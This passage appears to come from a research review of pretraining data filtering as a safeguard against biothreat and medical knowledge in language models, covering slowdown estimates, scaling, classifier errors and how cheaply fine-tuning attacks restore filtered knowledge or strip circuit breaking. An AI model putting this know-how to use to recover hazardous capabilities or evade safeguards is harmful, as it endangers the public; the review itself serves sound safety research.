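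Accuracy is a poor way to estimate the compute slowdown when the score is at chance. An untrained model also scores 25%, so a chance score could correspond to any slowdown, however large. Loss on text from the forget domain is more useful because it falls as a model improves, even while the model answers questions at random. The repaired multiple-choice questions could also give a rough estimate. For example, if the unfiltered model first reached 35% after a quarter of its training, the strong filter's slowdown on that test would be about fourfold.

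None of these scores measures practical help, and developers have started to use harder tests. Reflection's evaluation of Beam includes questions that give credit only if a model selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With five statements, a random selection would be right about 3% of the time, so guessing inflates the score much less. Reflection also gave models tasks to carry out with specialised tools.

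Even those tests don't involve a person using the model. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomized laboratory trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices. A trial of the same design that gave one group a filtered model and another its unfiltered counterpart would measure how filtering changes the help novices get, which is the effect developers care about.

### Does filtering remove useful biology?

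Much of the text that a biothreat filter removes is also useful in medicine, public health and basic research. A model that was not trained on it may be worse at explaining a vaccine or helping to plan a study of hepatitis. The sample keywords that O'Brien and colleagues publish include "bioinformatics", "coronaviruses" and "Taq DNA polymerase", an enzyme that laboratories routinely use to copy DNA.

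The paper's label counts suggest that most of what the keyword list removed fell outside the forget domain. Llama 3.3 70B reviewed about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged and classified only 11% as containing biothreat proxy knowledge. The list's precision was much higher, at 44% to 58%, on the team's labelled test sets, which contained a much larger share of relevant papers. If the reviewed documents were typical, about 30 million of the 35 million documents that the strong filter removed from the first stage fell outside the forget domain. A stricter version of the classifier, trained partly on the same labels, removed 0.94% of first-stage documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list removed.

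The weak filter also made many mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues print twelve randomly chosen documents that it removed from the final mixture. Four have nothing to do with biology: a report on oil prices during the pandemic, an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, a programmer's question about protecting software, and French translation exercises. The others cover subjects such as Crohn's disease, lung transplants, prostate cancer and combinations of antibiotics.

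O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the high rate of false positives and warn that removing so much text could affect models in ways that standard benchmarks miss. They argue that the losses are not inherent to filtering, because building better classifiers is a tractable engineering problem. Their results give this some support. Adding the classifier in the final stage nearly halved the share of documents removed and recovered almost all the lost points on MMLU, without a clear rise in proxy knowledge. They also refilled the mixture with documents that contained listed terms but had been approved by the classifier, which kept the amount of scientific text similar.

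This reply is convincing for basketball and oil prices, but less so for text that is both useful and hazardous, because even with a perfect classifier, someone would still have to decide where the boundary lies. O'Brien and colleagues avoid that decision by adopting WMDP-Bio as their target. Chen and colleagues also don't settle how far an intervention can separate harmful information from the legitimate science around it.

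The tests of harmless knowledge also don't show how much useful biology the model lost. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of their biology test because these subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable if the test is meant to cover only knowledge the filter should preserve, but it leaves out the subjects where legitimate users are most likely to notice a loss. A filtered model could therefore keep its high-school biology but be much less useful to a virologist.

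Keeping more borderline documents would help such users, but it would usually lower recall and so shorten the delay. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could instead serve legitimate users by filtering strictly, then giving trusted users access to a database of the removed knowledge. This would not restrict open-weight models, because anyone could connect a copy to a similar database.

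### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues found that developers including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic mention pretraining filters without giving precise details. Anthropic's post by Chen and colleagues goes further, describing the classifiers and reporting an effect on the model, but it omits the model's parameter count and the amount of text removed. Because the post describes an experiment, it does not establish which of Anthropic's released models, if any, used this filter.

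The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Reflection's safeguards at length, but they did not include a pretraining filter tailored to weapons knowledge. Reflection relied on post-training to handle harmful requests, and it reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of them. It rates the model's biological-weapons risk as "Limited", meaning the release does not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models. By that standard, a developer has little reason to filter out knowledge that competitors' models already provide.

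To estimate how long a deployed filter delays hazardous capabilities, outsiders would need its recall on real text, the share of the corpus it removed, and results from an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Training that comparison model is expensive at the largest scales. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs were small by industry standards, yet they required a computing contract worth $476,000. Developers could train matched pairs of smaller models instead, but they would need to know how a filter's effect changes with model size to apply the results to their largest models.

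## Does the delay grow or shrink as models get larger?

Developers can afford to train both a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one only at small sizes, so they have to extrapolate the comparison to larger models. If the skill-frequency formulas are right, the extrapolation is simple, because a given filter multiplies the required compute by the same factor at every size. Rathi and Radford measured that factor in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that it grew with model size. In the largest model, it was about 30 for a filter that removes documents and more than 7,000 for one that removes tokens.

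### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because the models they could train are too small to show any dangerous capability. The filtered domain includes symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology, but not epidemiology, psychiatry or non-medical genetics. Biology is the closest subject the models were supposed to keep. They trained the models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even the largest models did poorly on medical questions after training on ordinary web text.

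The team trained one series of models on unfiltered text and others on text filtered in one of three ways. Document filtering dropped whole documents. Loss masking kept every document but ignored the model's errors on medical tokens. Removal also ignored those errors, and blanked out the tokens themselves. Every model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, following the Chinchilla recipe.

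Token filtering needs a label for every token, and no such labels existed, so the team made them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They picked 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Tokens next to a medical one needed only a weak activation, so that the labels could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not only its noun. Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the labels. It reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages, compared with 0.941 for the classifier that judged whole documents.

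Even so, the document filter was less precise than the token filter. It classed 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in them were. Only about 23% of all documents had no medical tokens, so well over half of all documents passed the filter with some medical text inside. When the team trained models with 521 million parameters and varied the strictness of both filters, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens, the token filter harmed performance on biology less for the same harm to performance on medicine.

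### Where the 7,000 comes from

To calculate the compute slowdown, Rathi and Radford compare a filtered model with the unfiltered model that predicts medical text equally well. In an appendix, they describe finding this unfiltered model by plotting the unfiltered models' medical loss against compute on logarithmic axes, joining the points with straight lines, and reading off the compute at which the line reaches the filtered model's loss.

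For document filtering, a slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million, which is well inside the plotted range.

The 7,000-fold figure for token removal seems to come from extending the unfiltered models' trend line below the smallest of them. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so the largest model took about 890 times the compute of the smallest, which had 61 million parameters. An unfiltered model with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would have only 22 million parameters and use about an eighth of the smallest model's compute. The figure would fall within the measured range if the unfiltered series also included a 13-million-parameter model. The paper lists that architecture, but the only use it mentions for a model of that size is as a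 deliberately weak classifier.

Extending the line probably overstates the slowdown. If the loss has a floor, the true curve on logarithmic axes is steeper at low compute, so it would reach the filtered model's loss at a higher compute than the straight line does. The safer claim is that the slowdown is above 890, because the largest token-removal model predicts medical text worse than the smallest unfiltered model does.

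Loss also makes token filtering look more effective than it is. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this for loss masking, which acts directly on the errors that the loss adds up. A model that is never trained to predict medical words may give them low probabilities however much it understands about medicine. In one experiment, *Beyond Data Filtering* corrects for this by fitting an offset to each token's probability before comparing losses. Rathi and Radford don't describe such a correction.

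Other tests of the 1.8-billion-parameter models also showed that filtering reduced their medical knowledge. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged their answers to common health questions, and token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer. When asked how adults get botulism, the loss-masking model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, while the document-filtered model correctly named food as the source but got the bacteria wrong. These tests confirm the ranking of the filters, but they can't confirm a factor of 7,000, because the team found the smaller unfiltered models too weak to give any signal on such questions.

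### Neither number matches the prediction

F1 scores give a rough estimate of the leftover share. If precision and recall were equal, the token classifier would miss about 11% of medical tokens and the document classifier about 6% of medical documents. With $\alpha = 0.083$, the skill-frequency formulas then predict slowdowns of about 75× for token filtering and 230× for document filtering. The measured slowdown is about 90 times the prediction for token filtering and about an eighth of the prediction for document filtering.

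The shortfall for document filtering arises because the 6% doesn't count medical passages inside documents that the classifier correctly judged to be about something else. A 30-fold slowdown implies that about 17% of the medical text effectively remained after filtering.

The excess for tokens may arise because a model learns little from a stray medical token by itself, though this is conjecture. To learn that a drug treats a disease, a model needs to see both names. If removal blanks out 89% of medical tokens independently, both names survive about 1.1% of the time, and a leftover share of 1.1% predicts a slowdown of about 5,600. Real misses tend to cluster in the same passages, so the closeness to 7,000 is partly luck. This would also explain why blanking tokens out worked better than masking the loss, which leaves the context visible. Document recall overstates a document filter's effect,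 but if the conjecture is right, token recall understates a token filter's effect.

### A constant multiple or a growing one?

None of this explains why the slowdown grows. Suppose that loss on the forget domain falls with compute as $A\,C^{-\beta}$ without the filter and as $A'\,C^{-\beta'}$ with it. An unfiltered model with compute $C_0$ matches a filtered model with compute $C$ when

$$A\,C_0^{-\beta} = A'\,C^{-\beta'}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = \frac{C}{C_0} = \left(\frac{A'}{A}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\beta'/\beta}.$$

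If filtering leaves in a fixed share of the hazardous data, $A'$ changes but the exponent does not. Compute then drops out of the last term because $\beta' = \beta$, so the slowdown $S$ is constant. If filtering makes the exponent smaller, $S$ grows as a power of compute. Rathi and Radford report a smaller exponent on medical text for models trained with either document or token filtering.

If the delay were a constant multiple of compute, filtering would shift the whole loss curve right, so at any given compute the filtered models would be on an earlier, steeper part of it. Rathi and Radford found a flatter curve, so a constant multiple doesn't fit their results even if the loss has a floor.

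Other experiments support this. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that removing viral proteins from the pretraining data hurt larger models more, over a range from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They cite a similar trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

Projections depend heavily on how fast the slowdown grows with compute. Suppose document filtering's slowdown was 10 in the smallest model and 30 in the largest. The slowdown then grows as compute to the power 0.16, and would be about 220 at $10^{26}$ operations. If the filter had no effect on the smallest model, the power would be 0.5 and the projected slowdown about 15,000. If the slowdown did not grow with compute, it would still be 30. Both growing projections extend a trend measured over an 890-fold range of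 compute by a further factor of 250,000, so they mainly show how uncertain it is to project from small models.

If the slowdown grows with compute, the measured figure also understates the delay still to come. A slowdown of 30 means that today's filtered model matches an earlier unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. To match today's unfiltered model, a filtered model needs more compute, and the slowdown grows with that compute. If the slowdown grows as compute to the power of 0.16, the filtered model needs about 58 times the compute of today's unfiltered model, instead of 30 times. If the power is 0.5, it needs about 900 times.

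### Why might the slowdown grow?

Rathi and Radford describe the trend without testing a cause. Two explanations fit the skill-frequency picture, and both are inference.

One reason the delay could grow is that a filter removes some skills completely and others only in part. Suppose the unfiltered loss above its floor starts at 1 and falls as $C^{-0.04}$, roughly the exponent that $\alpha = 0.083$ implies. Suppose also that a tenth of the starting loss comes from skills with no documents left, and that the filter delays the others 30-fold. The overall slowdown is then about 105 at a compute of $10^6$ (in arbitrary units), 325 at $10^9$ and 1,300 at $10^{12}$. It rises because the unfiltered models keep improving at the skills in the missing tenth, which the filtered models never learn.

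In this example, the average slowdown grows, but every skill with some documents left still takes 30 times the compute to learn. A developer who assumed that the average of 1,300 applied to each hazardous skill would greatly overestimate the delay for most of them.

The second explanation is that models learn general material before specialised knowledge. Predicting a medical article takes grammar, common words and general science as well as medicine, and filtering hardly affects the first three. A small model is still learning those, so removing medical text slows it only a little. A larger unfiltered model has mostly learned them and improves by learning medicine itself, which the filtered model can't do. If this is right, the slowdown should level off once specialised knowledge accounts for nearly all the remaining improvement, whereas under the first explanation it keeps rising.

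Loss averaged over medical text can't separate the two. Researchers would have to track individual facts, count how many documents about each remain after filtering, and check whether facts with similar counts show the same delay at every model size.

### How much do labelling errors cost?

Rathi and Radford tested how much the result depends on accurate labels by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random, using models of up to 521 million parameters. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in ten raises that to about 19%. Most of the damage came from the first few errors, and further errors mattered less and less.

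The formulas predict this pattern. If a filter leaves 5% of the medical tokens, flipping a tenth of its labels raises the leftover share to 14%, and the predicted slowdown falls from a factor of about 320 to 44. Flipping three in ten raises the leftover share to 32% and lowers the slowdown to a factor of 9, so further errors can reduce it only a little more. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports a similar sensitivity in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, where filtering out Spanish became much less effective once a small share of the Spanish text got through.

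Starting the filter late also makes it less effective. When Rathi and Radford switched it on only after 40% of training, the slowdown shrank by about a factor of ten. A developer therefore can't save much by filtering only the last stage of pretraining.

Their remedy for a poor classifier is to lower its threshold until it removes nearly all medical text, along with a good deal of other text. This hurts general performance at every model size they tested. They argue that a large enough model can recover by learning the permitted subjects from whatever text about them remains. But if large models can learn biology from the little biology text that a harsh filter leaves, they may also be able to learn medicine from the little medical text it misses.

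### The case for a reversal

Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of U-shaped scaling, in which filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. This might happen because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from a few samples that the filter missed, or from examples that a search tool put in its prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* gives the same reason why small leaks could become dangerous as models grow.

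Larger models could need fewer examples to learn a capability without the delay shrinking as they grow. Suppose the number of documents a model needs falls with its size as $N^{-s}$, while developers keep increasing parameters and tokens in proportion. The compute multiple is then $r^{-2/(1+s)}$. With $r = 0.01$, it is 10,000 if $s = 0$, about 460 if $s = 0.5$ and 100 if $s = 1$. A higher $s$ means a shorter delay, but for any fixed $s$ the delay is the same at every scale. It would shrink with scale only if $s$ increased, so that each doubling in size reduced the number of documents needed by a larger factor than the last.

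The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues give some idea of $s$. The attack needed between 100 and 250 documents at every model size, so the number required fell by less than a factor of 2.5 while size grew about 22-fold. That puts $s$ below 0.3 for a meaningless trigger phrase, though it could be higher for a skill that builds on science the larger models have already learned.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filters for quality rather than hazardous content. Developers use these filters to clean up Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens and applied five standard filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of various sizes on each version, with many passes over the text. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions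 than on the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample, given enough training.

Deliberately adding random strings of letters to the training data did little harm to the larger models, and adding documents with their words in random order helped. A model with 330 million parameters did better when trained on real text plus up to four times as much shuffled text than when trained on the real text alone.

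By the end of training, every mixture had caught up except the most diluted one, which had eight times as much shuffled text. Mohri and colleagues suggest that shuffling a sentence about the capital of France still leaves "France" and "Paris" near each other, which a large enough model can use.

The text about a hazardous subject left over after filtering is often fragmentary, such as a garbled table, a list of references, or a passing mention. If large models learn from these fragments and small models don't, the effective leftover share rises with model size even though the filter and the corpus stay the same. This could cause a reversal that doesn't depend on $s$.

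The same results also suggest that removing text hurts large models more than small ones. Filtering out 87% of the data didn't hurt the small models, but the large ones would have learned something from the removed text. A hazard filter removes text that is far more informative about its subject than the average web page, so the gap on the forget domain might well keep widening. Mohri and colleagues measured average loss on general text and never removed a subject, so their experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

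They do suggest that filtering will become more work for developers as training runs grow. They project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would work better than training on one standard filtered version at about $10^{30}$ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current runs. A developer at that scale would want the text that today's quality filters discard, and would have to screen it for hazards. Most tests of hazard classifiers so far have used cleaner text.

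### Turning the slowdown into years

If the compute available for training grows by a factor $g$ each year, a slowdown of $S$ lasts

$$t = \frac{\ln S}{\ln g}$$

years. Fivefold growth turns a slowdown of 30 into about 2.1 years and one of 7,000 into 5.5. If better algorithms also make each operation three times as productive every year, effective compute grows 15-fold and the delays shrink to 1.3 and 3.3 years.

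Fivefold yearly growth is the top of the range that Sevilla and Roldán estimated in 2024, and other estimates are lower. Comparing GPT-3 with the largest runs of 2025 gave a little over threefold. Mohri and colleagues put the largest current runs at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030, which implies roughly threefold growth a year if the first figure dates from 2025. The threefold gain from algorithms is an illustrative assumption and is less certain than the growth figure, because an improvement that helps a model predict text in general may do little for a skill with only a few documents left.

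| Yearly growth in effective compute | Slowdown of 30 | Slowdown of 890 | Slowdown of 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (slower compute growth only) | 3.1 years | 6.2 years | 8.1 years |
| 5 times (faster compute growth only) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 9 times (slower growth and better algorithms) | 1.5 years | 3.1 years | 4.0 years |
| 15 times (faster growth and better algorithms) | 1.3 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |

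The delay depends on the logarithm of the slowdown, so replacing the disputed 7,000 with the safer 890 shortens it by only about nine months to two years. The growth rate of compute matters more, and it may not hold. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's scaling would then take until about 2050. If compute grows fivefold a year for three more years and then about 2.2-fold a year, which is half the pace on a logarithmic scale, a 7,000-fold slowdown would cause a delay of eight years instead of 5.5.

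If the slowdown grows with scale, the delay also gets longer. For the document filter, the projected slowdowns of 58 and 900 times correspond to delays of 2.5 and 4.2 years at fivefold annual growth, compared with 2.1 years if the slowdown stays constant.

### From medicine to weapons knowledge

The largest model in these experiments took about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations to train, around a million times fewer than the largest current runs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists how to scale data curation across data and model sizes as an open question. A small medical model also differs in ways other than size from a large model that might help with a weapon.

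Medicine is a very common subject; the document classifier found it in 18% of this corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter for biothreats removed just over 8% of theirs, and most of those documents were false alarms. How common a subject is makes no difference in the simplest formulas, because the slowdown multiple depends only on the share left after filtering. But a small unfiltered model may know so little about a rare subject that filtering has nothing to take away. A series of small models would then show no slowdown, whatever happened in larger ones.

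Rathi and Radford also used only 20 training tokens per parameter, and developers now train for much longer. Mohri and colleagues use a ratio of 600, taken from DeepSeek's V4 model. At that ratio, a model of the same size trained on fresh text filtered in the same way would be trained on 30 times as many leftover medical tokens. If the number of examples determines when a model learns a skill, a filter that looks strong at 20 tokens per parameter could look much weaker at 600.

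Good labels may also be harder to get. Rathi and Radford found 600 medical features in an existing model, but warn that small models may lack features fine enough to label more realistic and difficult subjects. Training a classifier on labels for whole documents or sentences worked almost as well in their tests, though the gap widened with scale. They also used annotating models far more capable than the ones they trained, which a developer filtering data for the world's most capable model could not do.

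## How much fine-tuning brings filtered knowledge back?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on text they choose. They don't have to wait for a larger model to learn a filtered skill from the few documents the filter missed, because they can supply more documents about it themselves. For these models, a long delay in pretraining offers little protection if a short fine-tuning run can teach the skill.

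### What the skill-frequency models imply

Adversarial fine-tuning trains a model further on material from the forget domain to restore capabilities that a safeguard removed. What follows is an inference from the equations of the skill-frequency theory, which was not built for this case.

Suppose a model learns a skill once it has seen $\tau$ examples of it. Filtered pretraining on $D$ examples has already supplied $Drp$ of these. If a share $q$ of the fine-tuning examples calls for the skill, the number of fine-tuning examples the model still needs is

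$$D_{\text{ft}} = \frac{\tau - Drp}{q} \le \frac{\tau}{q}.$$

In ordinary text $p$ might be one in a million, but $q$ can be close to 1 in text chosen to teach the skill. Fine-tuning then takes at most about $\tau$ examples, the number always required to learn the skill. The factor $1/r$, which sets the delay in pretraining, does not affect this number.

For example, suppose a skill comes up in one of every million examples, a model needs 1,000 examples of it to learn it, and the pretraining corpus has 10 billion examples. Without a filter, the corpus contains 10,000 examples of the skill, so the model learns it. A filter with 99% recall leaves only 100, and the model would need a corpus of 100 billion examples to reach 1,000 through pretraining alone. Fine-tuning on text in which half the examples call for the skill would supply the missing 900 in 1,800 examples.

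The network doesn't have to grow to regain a filtered skill, because fine-tuning moves that skill to the top of the ranking of skills. If the network is already full, the regained skill may displace something else.

This reasoning applies to one narrow skill. A subject such as virology consists of many skills, and each comes up only occasionally, even in a collection of virology papers. Restoring the whole subject therefore takes as long as relearning the rarest skill that the unfiltered model had learned. Larger unfiltered models have learned more of these rare skills, so they are harder for a filtered model to match.

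### Ten thousand steps on biothreat papers

O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest fine-tuning attack on language models that they knew of. They trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on all 24,453 biothreat-related papers collected by the makers of the WMDP benchmark. Two passes through the papers took up to 10,000 training steps and covered 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. Some of the benchmark's questions were based on papers in the collection, so the attack's training data matched the test unusually well.

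The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards. The experiment compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, both alone and with an added round of training against attacks on the model's internal signals.

It is less clear how far the filtered models had recovered by the end of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues describe them as resisting throughout its 305 million tokens, which implies that full recovery would take more. Maiwald and colleagues, whose own study concerns protein models, cite the same 305 million tokens as the amount it took to recover the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a better attack might succeed sooner than theirs.

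The model may have been slow to learn the subject from 24,453 papers because each fact was rare, even though nearly all the fine-tuning text was about that subject. The collection contains about 19 papers for each WMDP-Bio question, and the model was trained on each paper twice. If a typical fact appears in only a handful of papers, the model may have seen it a few dozen times at most. Someone who wanted to teach the model one particular method, and had many documents about it, might need far less text.

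The result was clearer when the team repeated the attack with unrelated text, replacing the biothreat papers with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking rapidly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores did not change. One would expect this if circuit breaking had only blocked access to knowledge that was still in the weights, while the filtered models had never learned it. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could accidentally remove a safeguard like circuit breaking.

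Several defences added to filtering did little to help the models resist fine-tuning. Circuit breaking perhaps helped slightly. Training on papers rewritten with false details seemed to make the models a little slower to learn the real facts, but the effect was too small to be convincing. No combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and also put a passage containing the answer in its prompt.

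Filtering protects against some kinds of behaviour better than others. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered models, so the threshold $\tau$ for such behaviour is probably very low.

### Why a high loss can be misleading

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning in their medical models. The unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), further trains a finished model so that medical text produces random internal signals while its signals on other text stay the same. They then fine-tuned each model on medical journal articles until it predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did.

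At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models needed more fine-tuning than the unlearned one in every case:

- 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering
- 3 times as many after loss masking
- 13 times as many after token removal

These results would have been hard to predict from the models' performance before the attack. The unlearned model started with a loss on medical text about three times that of the token-removal model, so it seemed to have much less medical knowledge. Most of that loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models improved gradually, as a model does when it has to learn something.

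One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Further fine-tuning only has to remove the wrapper. A score taken before any attack therefore can't show whether knowledge is missing or hidden.

The results also allow a rough check on the prediction that the number of tokens needed for recovery doesn't depend on the delay. Token removal had slowed medical learning at least 30 times as much as document filtering, but recovery took only about nine times as many tokens. This contradicts the simplest form of the theory, which predicts no difference, but the number of tokens needed did rise much more slowly than the delay.

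Larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover the hazardous knowledge, whichever safeguard they had. That share fell faster with unlearning than with filtering, so filtering's advantage grew with model size.

### Viral proteins, and a bill of under $80

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Researchers use these models to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The same abilities could help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually release the models' weights.

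ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. According to Maiwald and colleagues, Black et al. (2025) showed that fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities. But there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had come back.

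Maiwald and colleagues trained pairs of filtered and unfiltered models, using about 315 billion tokens for each model. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins and counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

Fine-tuning restored all of the filtered abilities. The largest model's ability to predict hidden amino acids in viral proteins took the most fine-tuning to restore, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ operations), or $47 to $79 of computing time. The range is wide because the team tested this model at only four points during fine-tuning. The ability to predict the effects of mutations returned after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs.

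Larger models took more compute to recover. On proteins from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and unclassified viruses, recovery took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters and 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million. The two smallest models had recovered by the first test. Part of the increase is because larger models use more compute per token, but the number of tokens also rose, from around 0.3 billion at 150 million parameters to about a billion at 650 million.

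Larger filtered models needed more tokens to catch up with their unfiltered counterparts, although the team had expected them to need fewer because larger models learn more from each token. They did improve faster per step, but filtering had also set them further behind, and this outweighed the faster learning. That fits the idea that a larger unfiltered model has learned more of the subject's rare skills, all of which the filtered model must acquire to catch up.

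Even so, catching up took much less viral data than the unfiltered models had trained on. The broadest filter removed 4.8% of the entries in the protein database. If viral proteins are average in length, the unfiltered models trained on about 15 billion tokens of them, about 15 times as many as the filtered 650-million-parameter model needed to recover.

The performance lost to filtering poorly predicted how much compute was needed to restore it. Filtering hurt performance most on human-infecting viruses not listed as pathogens of concern, largely because of retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models predicted best. Yet at 650 million parameters, both this group and influenza A had recovered by the first test, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs of fine-tuning. The pathogens of concern took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs, about a third as much as the phages and unclassified viruses. The headline compute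 figure is thus an upper estimate, because it is set by a large, mixed group of viruses that matter less for safety.

Fine-tuning the 650-million-parameter models until they caught up on viral proteins raised their loss on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. This was small compared with the gap of 0.36 to 0.44 that fine-tuning had closed on viral proteins. The increase is consistent with new skills displacing old ones, although any narrow fine-tuning can cause some forgetting.

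The regained ability also seems to be as useful as the original. Maiwald and colleagues further trained both the recovered 3-billion-parameter model and the unfiltered model on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral measurements held back for testing, the two models' rank correlations differed by only 0.001, where 1 is perfect agreement. A filtered model that had not been through the recovery step scored 0.063 lower.

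Given only measurements from non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, the same filtered model closed 63% of its gap to the original unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved when given these measurements, and stayed ahead. Some of what filtering removes can therefore return without any viral data.

These figures come from one training run per model and one type of architecture. The team trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original models of this type. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run might have left more for fine-tuning to recover.

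### Adding active suppression to the filter

A filtered model has had little training on the forget domain, but nothing in its training makes the domain harder to learn later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer could change that. They removed the documents with the most medical content from a web corpus, up to 20% of its tokens. Every 50 steps during pretraining on the rest, they took one gradient ascent step on a sample of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

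They used the same test as Rathi and Radford, fine-tuning the model on medical journal articles until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. Suppression increased the amount of fine-tuning needed at every model size, and by more in larger models.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
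| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The results for filtering alone are close to what the threshold rule predicts. The models differ ninefold in size and ninefold in pretraining data, but all needed about the same number of fine-tuning tokens to recover the filtered knowledge. As a share of pretraining, that amount fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%.

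Suppression is harder to explain in these terms. In Nam and colleagues' exact solution, pushing a skill below its initial strength lengthens the wait before it rises, but only logarithmically. If the filtered model starts at a strength of 0.01, that strength would have to fall to about $10^{-40}$ to make the wait 20 times as long. Suppression probably changes how the model organises what it knows as well as how much it knows. Glarou and Jaggi leave this question to future work.

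They found another case in which a high loss overstated how hard the knowledge was to restore. An optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters, keeps a running record of recent adjustments. When ordinary training and suppression shared one record, a model with 224 million parameters ended with a medical loss 25 above the unfiltered model's. With separate records, the increase was 8. But the model with the shared record was easier to restore. It needed 2.5 times as much fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone, while the model with separate records needed 3.4 times as much. Sharing the record also did far more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

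Suppression had modest side effects in the main experiments. At 1.03 billion parameters, it hardly changed the loss on general text and hurt performance on biology somewhat more than filtering alone did. But classifier mistakes do more harm with suppression than with filtering alone, because the model trains against any harmless document that ends up in the suppression set.

Every model in the study reached parity despite the twentyfold gain. At the largest size, suppression lasted for 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, or 0.010% of pretraining. That much fine-tuning costs about four cents in computing time at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume.

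### The costs side by side

The table brings together the main results for filtered models. For the protein models, the token counts are estimates from the reported compute.

| Study | Parameters | Safeguard | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining tokens | Matched the unfiltered model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Document filtering (biothreats) | Up to 305 million | 0.06% | Unclear |
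| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Token removal (medicine) | 13 times as many as after RMU | Falls with model size | Yes |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 150 million | Removal of viral proteins | 0.3 to 0.4 billion | About 0.1% | Yes |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 650 million | Removal of viral proteins | About 1 billion | About 0.3% | Yes |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Removal of viral proteins | 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.25% to 0.4% | Yes |
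| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Document filtering (medicine) | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Yes |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Token removal (medicine) | 0.23 million | 0.001% | Yes |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.010% | Yes |

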